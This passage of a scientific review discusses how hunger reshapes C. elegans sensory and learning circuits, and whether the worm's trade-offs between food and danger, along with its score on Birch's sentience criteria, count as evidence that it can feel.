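Hunger also weakens a worm's escape from heat. Thapliyal, Gopinath and Glauser (2026), in *Starvation transforms signal encoding in C. elegans thermoresponsive neurons*, warmed worms by 2 to 8°C with four-second infrared pulses and counted how many backed away. After an hour without food, the worms still responded to strong pulses as fed worms did. After six hours, they backed up hardly more often than they did with no heat. The smell of bacteria during the fast did not preserve the response. About 38 per cent of fed worms backed up without any pulse, so for the more detailed tests the researchers compared worms after one hour without food with worms after six.

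The response depends on the pair of AWC sensory neurons. After an hour without food, heat raised AWC's activity in nearly four out of five recordings. After six hours, a similar share showed either a fall in activity or a mixture of rises and falls. This change required another pair of neurons, ASI. Worms without ASI still backed away from heat after six hours, and their AWC neurons responded as they had at one hour. ASI releases two peptides, INS-32 and NLP-18, which help worms escape from heat early in a fast and suppress the escape later. Thapliyal and colleagues caution that ASI might have its effect while the worm is developing, before any fast begins.

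AWC also makes unfed worms stop showing their temperature preference, according to *Feeding state functionally reconfigures a sensory circuit to drive thermosensory behavioral plasticity*. AFD and its partner AIY, the main neurons that guide worms to their preferred temperature, responded to warming almost identically in fed and unfed worms. In unfed worms, however, AWC became more active as the temperature rose and inhibited AIA, an interneuron that normally holds back turning. These worms turned so often that they made no progress toward the cooler end. They headed there again when the researchers silenced AWC during the test or activated AIA with light. Hunger therefore masks the temperature preference without erasing it, and an hour of feeding brings the behaviour back. The effect depends on INS-1, an insulin-like peptide from the gut.

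Worms learn faster when they are hungry. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Hungry for Knowledge*, trained worms to dislike the smell of diacetyl by exposing them to it on a plate without food. Fed worms needed two hours of this at the standard concentration, while worms that had already spent an hour without food needed only one. An extra hour without food after the training did not help. Hungry worms also learned faster to like butanone, another smell, when the researchers paired it with food.

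Both improvements depend on octopamine, which only RIC neurons produce. Silencing these neurons removed the benefit when done during the hour without food but not when done during training, so octopamine seems to prepare the worm for learning and not to be needed afterward. It acts through one receptor on ASH when worms learn to avoid a smell, and through another on AIY when they learn to like one. Zhao and colleagues also gave octopamine to well-fed worms. An hour later, these worms learned both to avoid and to like smells as quickly as hungry worms did.

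### One hunger signal or many

The experiments point to different signals and different neurons:

| What hunger changes | Time without food | Signal | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a fructose ring | 1 hour | Less tyramine from RIM | ASH |
| Crossing copper | 3 hours | INS-31 from the gut | Neurons not yet identified |
| Leaving a glycerol ring | 6 hours | INS-37 from the gut | ADF |
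| Moving to a preferred temperature | 3 hours | INS-1 from the gut | AWC |
| Backing away from heat | 6 hours | INS-32 and NLP-18 from ASI | Possibly AWC |
| Learning about smells | 1 hour | Octopamine from RIC | ASH and AIY |

At first sight, hunger looks like a set of separate adjustments. The loss of temperature preference in unfed worms depends on INS-1 and not on ASI, while the loss of heat avoidance depends on ASI and not on INS-1. AWC takes part in both, but hunger makes it more active during gentle warming and less reliable in responding to sudden heat. INS-37 activates the DAF-2 receptor in ADF, whereas INS-1 seems to reduce signalling through the same receptor in AWC, so a worm several hours into a fast may have more insulin signalling in one neuron type and less in another.

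A common signal is still plausible. Three of the six effects start with peptides from the gut, and all six could follow from one shortage that gut cells detect. Zhao and colleagues measured 537 chemicals in worms and found that unfed worms differed clearly from fed ones after an hour, so hunger is a distinct condition of the whole body. One chemical that fell was kynurenic acid, which Ghosh and colleagues had suggested might link a lack of food to RIM. A common signal could also explain the staggered timing if it grew steadily, affecting learning at a low level and heat avoidance at a higher one.

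Octopamine is the best candidate among the neuromodulators for a common hunger signal. The RIC neurons respond to hunger, and their octopamine speeds up two kinds of learning through two separate targets. A common signal should work this way, but so far the evidence covers only learning. Ghosh and colleagues found that fed mutants without octopamine behaved normally at the fructose ring. This does not rule octopamine out, because losing a signal that rises during hunger might make little difference to a fed worm.

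The deciding experiment would create a false hunger signal in fed worms. Researchers could make RIC sensitive to light, activate it while the worms had plenty of food, and test the same strain on every behaviour in the table. They would also silence RIC in unfed worms. Repeating the activation test in mutants that cannot make octopamine would show whether any change depended on it. If octopamine is the common signal, activating RIC should make fed worms leave the rings, ignore heat, lose their temperature preference and learn faster, and silencing RIC should largely reverse those changes in unfed worms. If hunger is a set of separate adjustments, only learning and perhaps one or two other behaviours should change.

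The same tests on worms without the energy sensor AAK-2 in the gut would examine a third possibility, that hunger has one origin in the body but reaches the nervous system by several separate routes. This would be the case if disabling the sensor prevented every effect of hunger, but no single neuron or neuromodulator could reproduce them all. The present evidence fits this possibility best, though nobody has shown that the gut's energy sensor affects heat avoidance or learning.

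### Whether anything in the worm represents hunger

A common signal would not necessarily represent hunger. A representation is an internal signal that stands for something and can guide action when that thing is absent. A signal that represents hunger normally tracks a shortage of food, and can make the worm act as if it were short of food even when it is not.

The review *Multimodal sensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes tyramine as representing the worm's metabolic state, with high levels meaning that the worm is well fed. Ghosh and colleagues' experiments give this some support. Unfed worms with added tyramine behaved as if they had eaten, and fed worms with a silenced RIM behaved as if they had not. Octopamine is an even clearer case, since it made fed worms learn faster, as hunger does.

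This is a low standard, however, since a faulty fuel gauge can also make a car slow down when its tank is full. The candidates in the worm carry information besides hunger. RIM's activity depends on how strong the barrier is and how much food the worm can smell, so high tyramine could mean that the worm has eaten or that it is close to danger. ADF responds more strongly to diacetyl in hungry worms than in fed ones, and more strongly still in infected worms, which behave as if they were fed. Serotonin has no fixed meaning either. Extra serotonin makes unfed worms react to a repellent much as fed worms do, yet a moderate release from ADF makes fasting worms bolder.

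Alternatively, hunger may only change how strongly neurons respond to other things. ADF gains a receptor, AWC responds differently to heat, and ASH responds less to concentrated glycerol. Davis, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Satiety behavior is regulated by ASI/ASH reciprocal antagonism*, found a similar change in ASI, which responds to nutrients. After six hours without food, ASI responded more strongly to a weak nutrient broth than in fed worms, but not to a concentrated one. Davis and colleagues also suggest that hunger reduces ASH's response to harmful salt when nutrients are present, but their measurements did not show a statistically significant drop.

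RIC may work in the same way. It responded to diacetyl and butanone after an hour without food, but to neither in fed worms. Its resting voltage was the same in fed and unfed worms, which suggests that hunger made it more responsive without making it more active at rest. But silencing RIC while the worms were on an empty plate removed the benefit to learning, so it must have been doing something before the training began, though Zhao and colleagues' recordings do not show what.

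Recording from the whole brain could separate these accounts. Researchers would need to keep worms for several hours in unchanging surroundings, with no food, no smells and nothing to avoid. If one or more neurons represent hunger, their activity should change steadily as the fast goes on. Researchers could then impose the pattern seen six hours into the fast on a fed worm and see whether it behaved as if it had fasted, including in situations not used to identify the pattern. If hunger only changes sensitivities, activity in the resting brain should stay much the same throughout the fast, and fed and unfed worms should differ only once there is something to smell, touch or escape from.

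## Judging whether weighing food against danger shows feeling

A hungry worm that crosses copper to reach a food smell puts up with something harmful to get something it needs. Biologists call this balancing of one drive against another a motivational trade-off. Many count it as a marker of sentience, an observable feature that raises the probability that an animal has good or bad experiences. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 paper on crows and their relatives, treats trade-offs as perhaps the strongest evidence about an animal's evaluative experience. If that is right, the worm's behaviour is some evidence that it feels hunger.

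### Pleasure as a common scale

The physiologist Michel Cabanac gave the best-known argument for this inference in 1992. An animal often has to choose between very different things, such as water, warmth, a sweet taste and safety. To choose well, it needs a common measure for comparing them, much as prices let a shopper compare bread with shoes. Cabanac proposed that conscious pleasure is this measure, as *Towards a comparative science of emotion* explains. On his account, cold feels bad, sweetness feels good, and the animal carries on as long as the experience feels good on balance.

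Cabanac's experiments with rats tested whether animals balance unlike things against each other. The philosophers Brown and Birch (2025) describe two of them in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* In 1982, rats that had to pass through a cold tunnel to reach food ate larger meals and made fewer trips. In 1998, Balasko and Cabanac kept rats short of water and varied both the amount of saccharin in their drink and the temperature of the tunnel leading to it. The rats drank a little more with each increase in warmth or sweetness, and the researchers could predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination of the two.

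In much older experiments on electric shock and eating, rats stopped caring about one once the other was strong enough. Balasko and Cabanac's smooth results looked more like weighing one thing against another. Cabanac's group also cited work on electrical stimulation of the brain, which can be rewarding without the animal ever getting enough of it. That suggests a general reward signal, separate from hunger or thirst. Other researchers ran similar experiments on fish.

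These experiments support the idea that rats use a common measure, but they don't show that the rats feel it. Any device that adds two weighted signals will trade one off smoothly against the other. Suppose a machine dispensed water according to the rule

intake = a × sweetness + b × temperature

with *a* and *b* fixed. An experimenter could map its trade-offs exactly and predict its output at an untried combination, and nobody would think it enjoyed anything. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) makes a similar point: Cabanac's idea explains value-based choice without showing that every such choice involves conscious pleasure.

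It is also unclear whether people use feeling to weigh one need against another. Simon Brown argued in a 2022 commentary that pain may make trade-offs harder, because it captures attention and crowds out other needs. Someone who has just stubbed a toe will find it hard to weigh the pain against being late for an appointment. In experiments, pain made people worse at telling high tones from low ones, and made them take more risks and favour immediate rewards. Brown and Birch suggest that feeling might still drive an older and quicker way of choosing, in which worsening cold pushes an animal away from the sugar without careful comparison.

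### Crabs and bees

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some snail species to others. In 2009 Appel and Elwood adapted shells to shock the crab's abdomen and slowly raised the voltage. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, the type of shell did not affect the voltage at which crabs first flinched, but crabs abandoned the less preferred shells at a lower voltage. In a second experiment, which used ten shocks at a constant voltage, more crabs left the less preferred shells. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* reports that hermit crabs are also less likely to leave their shells when the water smells of a predator.

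These experiments rest on the idea that a reflex should be the same whatever else the animal needs, so flinching is a reflex and leaving the shell is a decision. Sherrington's spinal dogs make that contrast less sharp, since one of their reflexes could displace another without the brain. But the crabs combine much more information. They judge a shell by its size, weight, fit and colour, and can use memory, sight or touch. For 24 hours after a shock, they were readier to inspect and choose other shells.

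Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, gave bees a choice that depended on memory. Each bee entered an arena alone and found four feeders, two marked pink and two yellow. Feeders of one colour always held a 40 per cent sugar solution, while the others held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group. After the bee had made several trips, the researchers heated the two feeders of the first colour to 55°C and let it forage again.

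When all four feeders held the same solution, the share of feeding at the heated pair fell from 50 to 30 per cent. When the cool feeders held weaker solutions, the bees used the hot ones more. Bees cannot detect unscented sugar until they taste it, so to choose well before feeding they had to rely on what they had learnt about the feeders. They did learn, as they landed without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last.

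Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda disputed the result in *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*. They accept that the bees used memory. But if heat lowers a feeder's value by a fixed amount, a very simple decision rule can produce the pattern, and even microbes have hard-wired responses of that sort. Showing flexible weighing requires a statistical interaction, in which the effect of heat depends on the sugar available elsewhere. Gibbons's group had found one, but Read and Nityananda did not when they reanalysed the data.

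The disagreement is largely about whether the statistical model should let each bee have its own reaction to heat. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* (2026), argue that it should, because the bees varied widely, and report the interaction at p = 0.033. They also point to a separate test with unheated feeders that held only water. The bees avoided the colour that had been hot if the sugar had been equal, but preferred it if it had offered more sugar. That test used only ten bees. In January 2026 Read and Nityananda replied with *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs*. There is therefore good evidence that bees choose from memory, but modest and disputed evidence that they weigh heat flexibly.

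### The worm and octanol

Zalucki and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that trade-offs reveal sentience in worms, and looked for a circuit that produces a trade-off. They chose the response to octanol because biologists already knew a good deal about the neurons involved.

*Dissecting the Serotonergic Food Signal Stimulating Sensory-Mediated Aversive Behavior in C. elegans* (Harris, Korchnak and colleagues, 2011) describes the test, in which the experimenter dips a hair in dilute octanol, holds it in front of a worm crawling forward, and times how long the worm takes to reverse. Worms on food reverse within 3 to 5 seconds and worms off food within 8 to 10, according to the paper *NPR-9, a Galanin-Like G-Protein Coupled Receptor*. A worm on food backs up a short way, then crawls forward again to keep feeding, while a worm off food backs up further and turns to search elsewhere.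 Zalucki and colleagues interpret the delay as a trade-off in which the hungry worm tolerates octanol in the hope of finding food.

"Hungry" is too strong a word for these worms. Harris and colleagues tested well-fed young adults after about ten minutes on a bare plate, which is too short a fast to make worms more likely to cross the sugar ring. The plate where the "hungry" worms were exposed to octanol also had no food for them to reach. The test shows that worms retreat faster when they are on food, which is closer to a change in sensitivity than to a choice between food and danger. The copper and sugar barriers are better examples of a trade-off.

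Zalucki and colleagues assign the choice to five types of neuron, each a left and right pair, so ten cells in all:

| Neuron | Part it plays | When researchers remove or silence it | When it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | Detects octanol | Fed and hungry worms ignore dilute octanol | Worms back away, whether fed or hungry |
| AWC | Responds to food smells, which quiet it | With food smells quieting it, reversals start sooner and are shorter | Reversals last longer, but it does not start them |
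| AIB | Combines signals from ASH and AWC | Hungry worms without it retreat as fast as fed ones; fed worms with weakened AIB retreat as slowly as hungry ones | Worms reverse |
| RIM | Adjusts the link between AIB and AVA | Silencing it suppresses reversals, but worms without it can still make long ones | Worms reverse |
| AVA | Drives backward crawling | Worms stop reversing | Worms reverse |

In their account, the smell of food quiets AWC. Food also prompts the NSM neurons to release serotonin, which makes ASH's signal more effective and inhibits AIB, so the worm retreats quickly and briefly. Off food, AWC is active and excites AIB, while octopamine and tyramine block any remaining effect of serotonin on ASH. The worm then retreats late and moves away from the repellent smell.

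Zalucki and colleagues conclude that these five types are both necessary and sufficient for the trade-off, but their experiments don't fully support this. They acknowledge that nobody had removed or activated RIM or AVA and then measured the response to octanol. The results for those two concern reversals in general. A worm without working AVA neurons cannot back away from anything, just as a person whose leg nerves were cut could not walk out of a burning room. AVA is therefore necessary for the movement, but this is only weak evidence that it helps weigh food against danger.

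The AIB results are also hard to reconcile. Killing AIB speeds up hungry worms, but weakening it slows down fed ones. If AIB simply set the length of the delay, we wouldn't expect both results. Perhaps AIB does different things on and off food, or weakening a neuron has different effects from killing it.

There is even less evidence that the five cell types are sufficient. Activating AIB or AVA with light triggers a reversal but does not reproduce the difference between fed and hungry worms. That difference also depends on cells outside the five types. Harris and colleagues found that food speeds up the retreat only if serotonin from NSM reaches receptors on ASH and on another interneuron, RIA, which Zalucki and colleagues leave out. But the rest of Zalucki and colleagues' argument depends only on the circuit being small and fairly ordinary, which it would still be with NSM and RIA added.

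### The spinal cord, the retina and the visual cortex

Zalucki and colleagues next compare the worm's circuit with three parts of the mammalian nervous system that, they argue, do not produce experience by themselves.

In the spinal cord, a stretched muscle sends signals to one pool of interneurons and then to another, and some signals skip the first pool. ASH likewise connects to all three layers of the worm's interneurons. Some spinal interneurons combine signals from muscles and tendons, much as AIB combines signals from ASH and AWC. The retina has three kinds of interneuron between its light-sensitive cells and the cells that send signals to the brain. People can have visual sensations when doctors stimulate the optic nerve directly, so seeing does not require the retina. The layers of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes, connect to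 one another much as the worm's do. People can see flashes when researchers stimulate later visual areas, which suggests that V1 isn't essential either.

Zalucki and colleagues infer that the worm's circuit probably doesn't produce experience, and that trade-offs are not enough to show that an animal is sentient. Their comparison of the circuit with the retina and V1 supports the second conclusion better than the first. The resemblance is loose, because almost any sensory system has layers of interneurons between its input and output. They note that the retina has less feedback than the worm's circuit, and that feedback connections outnumber forward ones in the visual pathway, while the reverse is true in the worm. The later visual areas, where they think visual experience arises, also have a layered structure much like V1's. So we can't use resemblance to V1 to judge which circuits produce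 experience.

Zalucki and colleagues are also comparing one part of a brain with another. V1 cannot produce sight on its own, but it belongs to a brain that can. The ten cells of the octanol circuit are likewise a small part of the worm's brain, and if a worm feels anything, the feeling may depend on much more than those ten. To rule this out, they need their further view that experience requires higher processing like that of the human cortex, which is a theory of consciousness and not a finding about worms.

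Their other argument, which doesn't depend on circuits, is that different causes can have the same effect. People know from their own case that feelings can cause flexible behaviour, but it doesn't follow that feelings cause similar behaviour in a worm. That is correct, so the inference is uncertain. A similar effect can still be some evidence of a similar cause, especially in closely related animals.

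### Whether knowing the circuit makes feeling unnecessary

The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs went further in a 2025 commentary on Birch's criteria for sentience, which include the worm's balancing of hunger against the risk of drying out. Brembs argues that once biologists know the circuit, this trade-off comes down to a single inhibitory synapse, and that this explanation discredits the description of an animal weighing its options. He draws a parallel with courting fruit flies, in which rising dopamine progressively suppresses the neurons that detect threats, so a fly that continues despite danger has not weighed the danger against the mate. He expects neurobiologists to find more such cases, which would threaten every criterion that depends on how researchers classify behaviour.

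The worm's response to food and danger involves more than one synapse. In Ghosh and colleagues' sugar ring experiment, RIM influences ASH without any synapse, and a second pathway contributes in longer fasts. Harris, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Molecular and cellular modulators for multisensory integration in C. elegans*, also found several neurons and modulators at work when worms face food and a repellent odour together. However, Brembs's argument would be much the same with more synapses, because it depends on the idea that a full explanation in terms of neurons leaves no room for weighing or feeling.

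Zalucki and colleagues raise the same possibility when they ask whether a known circuit means that experience has been "explained or explained away", and they extend it to hungry mice. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which activates a group of neurons in the hypothalamus. Through one of their connections, these neurons make a mouse look for food and eat. The cortex also influences this system, but Zalucki and colleagues expect that tracing its circuits will only strengthen the case that circuitry, not the quality of the experience, explains the behaviour.

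Explaining an animal's behavior by a known circuit does not show that the animal feels nothing, because the same reasoning would rule out human pain. Suppose neuroscientists traced every step from a burnt hand to the cry, the bandage and the words "it hurts". The circuits would explain everything the person did, but we should still believe that the person felt pain.

Explaining the behavior by a circuit does not rule out feeling, because the circuit and the feeling may not be rival explanations. If pain consists in certain activity in the brain, then tracing that activity locates the pain. Physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules without showing that heat doesn't exist. Some philosophers hold that feelings accompany brain activity but have no effects of their own. A complete account of the circuit would be compatible with feeling on that view too.

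Still, tracing the circuit behind a behaviour matters more for worms than for people. We believe in human pain because each of us feels it and because other people, who are built like us, describe it. Tracing the circuit wouldn't weaken that evidence. For worms, the proposed evidence of feeling is the way they trade off food against danger. If a process without feeling could produce that behaviour just as easily, the behaviour is weak evidence of feeling, though worms might still feel.

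Zalucki and colleagues say that experience may have a function, and they restrict their argument to circuits known to operate below the threshold of consciousness. Their argument therefore applies to the worm only if we know that its circuit is one of these, and the loose comparison with the retina, the spinal cord and V1 doesn't establish that.

### Seven ways to make a trade-off

Brown and Birch defend the test but think researchers have used it too broadly. They do not want to drop it just because worms pass, since nobody can rule out that worms are sentient. They concede that its link to consciousness is largely unexamined. Researchers can compare conscious with unconscious vision in people but cannot reliably do the same with good and bad feelings, so it is unclear whether people could make trade-offs just as well without feeling anything. Researchers also do not know how closely the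 ability to make trade-offs correlates with other markers of sentience across species.

They propose asking what produces the trade-off, and list seven possibilities:

| Mechanism | How the animal comes to choose | Feeling involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers its feelings along with other information and decides explicitly | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | It feels, remembers or imagines several good and bad things at once, and their relative strength settles the matter | Yes |
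| Attention capture | Signals compete before reaching awareness; the winner alone is felt, and drives the action | Yes |
| Affectively learned habits | Past pleasures and pains have trained a habit, so it need not feel anything when it chooses | Yes |
| Unconscious capture | Unfelt states compete and suppress one another | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal has trained a habit | No |
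| Fixed decision rule | Evolution has supplied an inflexible rule that balances costs and benefits | No |

Cabanac's theory is a version of automatic affective competition. Brown and Birch illustrate the fixed rule with wasps that lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids. Some species leave a patch with a probability that depends on how many hosts they have met there. The rule balances the eggs a wasp could lay now against a better patch elsewhere, though the wasp need not compare the two. Brown and Birch use the worm to illustrate unconscious capture, because lack of food suppresses its sensitivity to danger.

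Experiments could help separate the seven. If pain works by capturing attention, present heat should probably count for more than remembered heat, so a bee sitting on a hot feeder would need more sugar to make up for the heat than a bee choosing from memory. Brown and Birch stress that present pain doesn't always count for more, because people sometimes accept a larger pain now to avoid dreading a smaller one later.

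They argue that a trade-off is the strongest evidence of feeling when the animal combines good and bad values with a representation of its surroundings, and draws on several senses or on events at different times. The evidence is also stronger when the choice interacts with attention and memory, and when fast, centralised decision-making takes over as the stimulus grows more intense. They find some of these features in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees, and none in nematodes.

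They exclude the worm for several reasons. One or two pairs of neurons typically detect each stimulus, and the worm goes forwards or backwards according to a weighted sum of the signals, sometimes computed inside a single neuron. Diacetyl attracts the worm directly, and nothing suggests that the worm represents the food that the smell usually signals. Hunger changes the sensitivity of particular neurons but, as far as anyone can tell, isn't part of a representation of the animal's overall condition. The worm also has few kinds of movement and seems to learn only simple things. Because it has few smell neurons, odours interfere with one another and it sometimes chooses inconsistently, although other animals do that too.

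"None" may be slightly too strong, because the barrier tests combine taste-like and smell-like signals, and tyramine partly reflects whether the worm has eaten. The best evidence against the exclusion is a 2021 maze experiment that both groups discuss. Worms learnt to find food in a T-shaped maze using touch and the position of their bodies, and kept doing so after the researchers removed the food cues. Brown and Birch accept that this may be a form of spatial learning.

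Researchers could combine that maze with the bee experiment. They would train worms with plentiful food beyond a copper strip in one arm and a little food with no strip in the other, then remove the food and copper and see which arm hungry and fed worms enter. If hunger changed the worms' choice, that choice would be hard to explain as a response to competing stimuli, since the food and copper would be gone. It could still be an unconsciously learned habit, but the evidence for worms would be closer to that for bees.

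### Food that takes more effort to eat

The worm also makes trade-offs that don't involve danger. People value a reward less when it takes effort to get, which economists call effort discounting. Someone might prefer a dollar for doing nothing to five dollars for repeatedly squeezing a stiff handgrip. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) asked whether worms behave similarly.

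Researchers treated edible bacteria with an antibiotic that makes the cells grow into long filaments. Worms pumped their throats equally fast on normal and elongated bacteria but stored less fat on the elongated ones, so they apparently got less food from each pump. The treatment didn't measurably alter the bacteria's protein, carbohydrate or fat. To check that the smell hadn't changed either, the researchers put both foods in a T-shaped maze with a poison that paralysed worms on arrival. About equal numbers of worms ended up on each food.

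Without the poison, worms could sample both foods for an hour. The group scored their preference from 1 (all worms on normal food) to −1 (all on elongated food). At equal density the score was 0.10, meaning roughly 55 worms on normal food for every 45 on elongated. When the elongated food was one and a half times as dense, the worms were nearly indifferent, at 0.03. At twice the density they preferred it, at −0.17. An economic model then predicted the densities at which worms would be indifferent in new combinations.

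These results closely resemble those from Balasko and Cabanac's rats. Worms trade off effort against food in a graded way, and researchers can predict the trade-off for combinations they have not yet tested. Anyone who takes the rats' smooth trade-offs as evidence of felt pleasure should count the worms' trade-offs as evidence too. The dopamine findings add only limited support for the parallel. Dopamine also affects effort discounting in rodents, but of five worm strains with altered dopamine signalling, only the one without the receptor DOP-3 differed clearly from normal worms.

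The worms' preference probably arises from a much simpler mechanism than comparing values. Worms left patches of elongated food more often than patches of normal food. If they enter both kinds of patch equally often but leave the difficult, elongated food about 22 per cent faster, the worms on food will eventually split about 55 to 45 in favour of normal food, without any worm comparing the two. Each worm would need to respond only to the food in its mouth, much like wasps following their rule for leaving a patch. This explanation would be less convincing if worms left elongated food sooner after recently eating normal food, because they would then be comparing their current food with food they had eaten earlier.

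## Scoring the worm on lists of signs of sentience

Since a trade-off on its own is weak evidence of feeling, researchers use the marker method, in which they look for several different signs and take the possibility of feeling more seriously the more signs an animal shows. In LSE's *Invertebrate sentience, welfare and policy* (2023), one of the researchers behind the best-known list of signs compares the problem to judging pain in babies. Into the 1980s, many surgeons rarely gave babies anaesthetics because they took the screaming and writhing for reflexes. Nobody has since proved that babies feel pain, but hardly anyone doubts it now. The same reasoning applies to any animal that cannot describe its feelings, so long as researchers look for the same signs in every species.

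### Eight criteria for crabs and octopuses

In 2020 the UK government asked a group led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch whether two kinds of invertebrate are sentient: cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives). Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and used eight criteria:

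1. Nociceptors: the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli.
2. Integration: it has brain regions that can combine information from different senses.
3. Pathways: nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Drug responses: painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own chemicals change its response to harm, in a way that fits the idea that they ease pain.
5. Trade-offs: it weighs harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest a common scale of value.
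6. Self-protection: it tends or guards a wound in a way that suggests it represents where the injury is.
7. Associative learning: it learns, for example, to avoid a smell that came with a shock. Simply becoming more or less sensitive to a repeated stimulus does not count.
8. Valuing pain relief: when injured, it learns to take a painkiller, prefers a place where it can get one, or puts the painkiller ahead of food.

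For each criterion the group recorded how confident they were that the animals meet it. Only high or very high confidence counts towards the overall grade:

| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong |
| 5–6 | Strong |
| 3–4 | Substantial |
| 2 | Some |
| 0–1 | Unknown, or unlikely if good studies show that the other signs are absent |

Birch and colleagues call this a rule of thumb. They think valuing pain relief is compelling evidence by itself and having nociceptors is not, but they gave the criteria no numerical weights because the numbers would have been partly arbitrary. Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria, while current evidence does not convincingly show that jellyfish or sea anemones meet any.

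Octopuses met seven of the criteria, which is very strong evidence. True crabs met five, which is strong evidence, and the journal version, *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022), gave them the same grade. Hermit crabs and their relatives met three. The group recommended that UK welfare law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient. According to LSE's *Animal welfare protection for octopuses*, this persuaded the government to widen its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill, which became law in 2022.

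### The worm's score

Birch and colleagues designed the framework so that others could apply it to other animals, but they did not score *C. elegans* themselves. Zalucki and colleagues judge that it meets five of the criteria, though they do not believe that worms are conscious. The philosopher Kristin Andrews is confident that it meets four, and concluded in a 2024 paper that the evidence of sentience in the worm is substantial, as Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* reports. Several of the experiments behind these scores appear in Irvine's *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain* (2020).

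| Criterion | Evidence in the worm | Zalucki and colleagues | Andrews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | ASH and other neurons detect harmful chemicals and heat | Yes | Yes |
| Integration | Interneurons in the nerve ring combine signals from several senses | Yes | Yes |
| Pathways | The wiring map shows ASH connecting to those interneurons | Not counted | Not counted |
| Drug responses | Morphine makes worms avoid harmful heat less; the worm's own opioids weaken its retreat when food is present | Yes | Yes |
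| Trade-offs | Hungry worms cross copper or concentrated sugar to reach a food smell | Yes | Not counted |
| Self-protection | Neither scorer cites any wound-tending | Not counted | Not counted |
| Associative learning | Worms avoid a smell for up to 24 hours after meeting it together with acid | Yes | Yes |
| Valuing pain relief | Irvine knew of no comparable experiment in worms | Not counted | Not counted |

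Oddly, neither scorer counts the pathways. Given the wiring map, anyone who accepts that the nerve ring integrates the senses should accept the pathways too. The worm would then meet six criteria in Zalucki and colleagues' scoring and five in Andrews's, which would raise Andrews's grade from substantial to strong.

### Why the scores differ

The scorers mostly agree about what worms do. They disagree about how much an animal has to do to meet each criterion.

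Birch and colleagues raised their doubt about the worm's trade-offs while discussing cuttlefish. Hungry cuttlefish tolerated a weak imitation of an approaching predator for longer than fed ones did, but not a strong one. This could be a trade-off, or hunger could make the cuttlefish less sensitive to threats, as the group thinks it does in *C. elegans*. To tell the two apart, they suggest offering better food while keeping hunger, the threat and the strength of the food signal constant. An animal that then accepts more danger is responding to the value of the reward. Without such a test, the group had only medium confidence in trade-offs even in octopuses, so Zalucki and colleagues credit the worm with a criterion that octopuses have not officially met.

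Whether the worm has an integrating brain region depends partly on how "region" is defined. Zalucki and colleagues define a brain as a centralised, integrated set of neurons with executive control, and the nerve ring fits that definition. Its interneurons form a bottleneck through which signals from different senses must pass on their way to the muscles. Irvine, however, thinks the worm has little centralised processing. Birch and colleagues' wording requires only that the region can combine information from different senses, which favours the worm, but they were stricter in practice. They had low confidence that the nautilus meets this criterion, because its brain, though it has several lobes, lacks the structures that octopuses use for learning and memory. By that standard, it would be hard to rate the worm's nerve ring, which has 180 neurons, any higher.

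Birch and colleagues accept any associative learning as meeting their learning criterion, so the worm qualifies. They also say that people can form simple associations unconsciously, and that some kinds of learning are more strongly linked to sentience. These include reversal learning, in which the animal has to cope when the rewarded and unrewarded options swap, and learning to connect two events separated by a gap in time. A scorer who wants this criterion to separate conscious animals from unconscious ones will need stronger evidence than a worm learning to avoid a smell.

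The drug result may add little to the finding that worms have nociceptors. Irvine argues that animals with nociceptors always seem to have a way of damping them, since an animal sometimes has to feed or flee while injured. Morphine acts on that damping system. If Irvine is right, animals that meet one criterion will nearly always meet the other, and counting both is close to counting the same fact twice. In her foreword to the review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton asked a similar question about the two criteria that involve painkillers.

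Even if these doubts lead a sceptic to reject integration, pathways and trade-offs, the worm still meets the criteria for nociceptors, drug responses and learning. Meeting three criteria counts as substantial evidence, the same grade hermit crabs receive. To lower the grade to "unknown or unlikely", the sceptic must also reject the drug responses and the learning, which means demanding more than the criteria state.

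Legal protection does not closely follow an animal's score. For the nautilus, Birch and colleagues had high confidence in only one criterion, the presence of nociceptors, and they inferred even that from other molluscs. UK law protects the nautilus because it is a cephalopod, like the octopus, just as mammals that nobody has tested benefit from what researchers know about rats. The worm scores higher than the nautilus, but it has no close relative with a better score.

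### Rejecting the markers that worms pass

In *New paper in Mind & Language*, Andrews thinks that the worm's score leaves researchers with a trilemma. They can accept that worms are conscious, reject the markers that worms show, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious.

Irvine rejects many of the markers. She reasons that in a good experiment on pain, the harmful stimulus must cause pain, and the pain must cause the behaviour that the experimenter measures. But nociception comes before pain and can produce a good deal of behaviour by itself, so researchers need to measure behaviour that nociception alone cannot produce. Irvine assumes that *C. elegans* feels no pain and uses the worm to find out how much behaviour nociception can produce.

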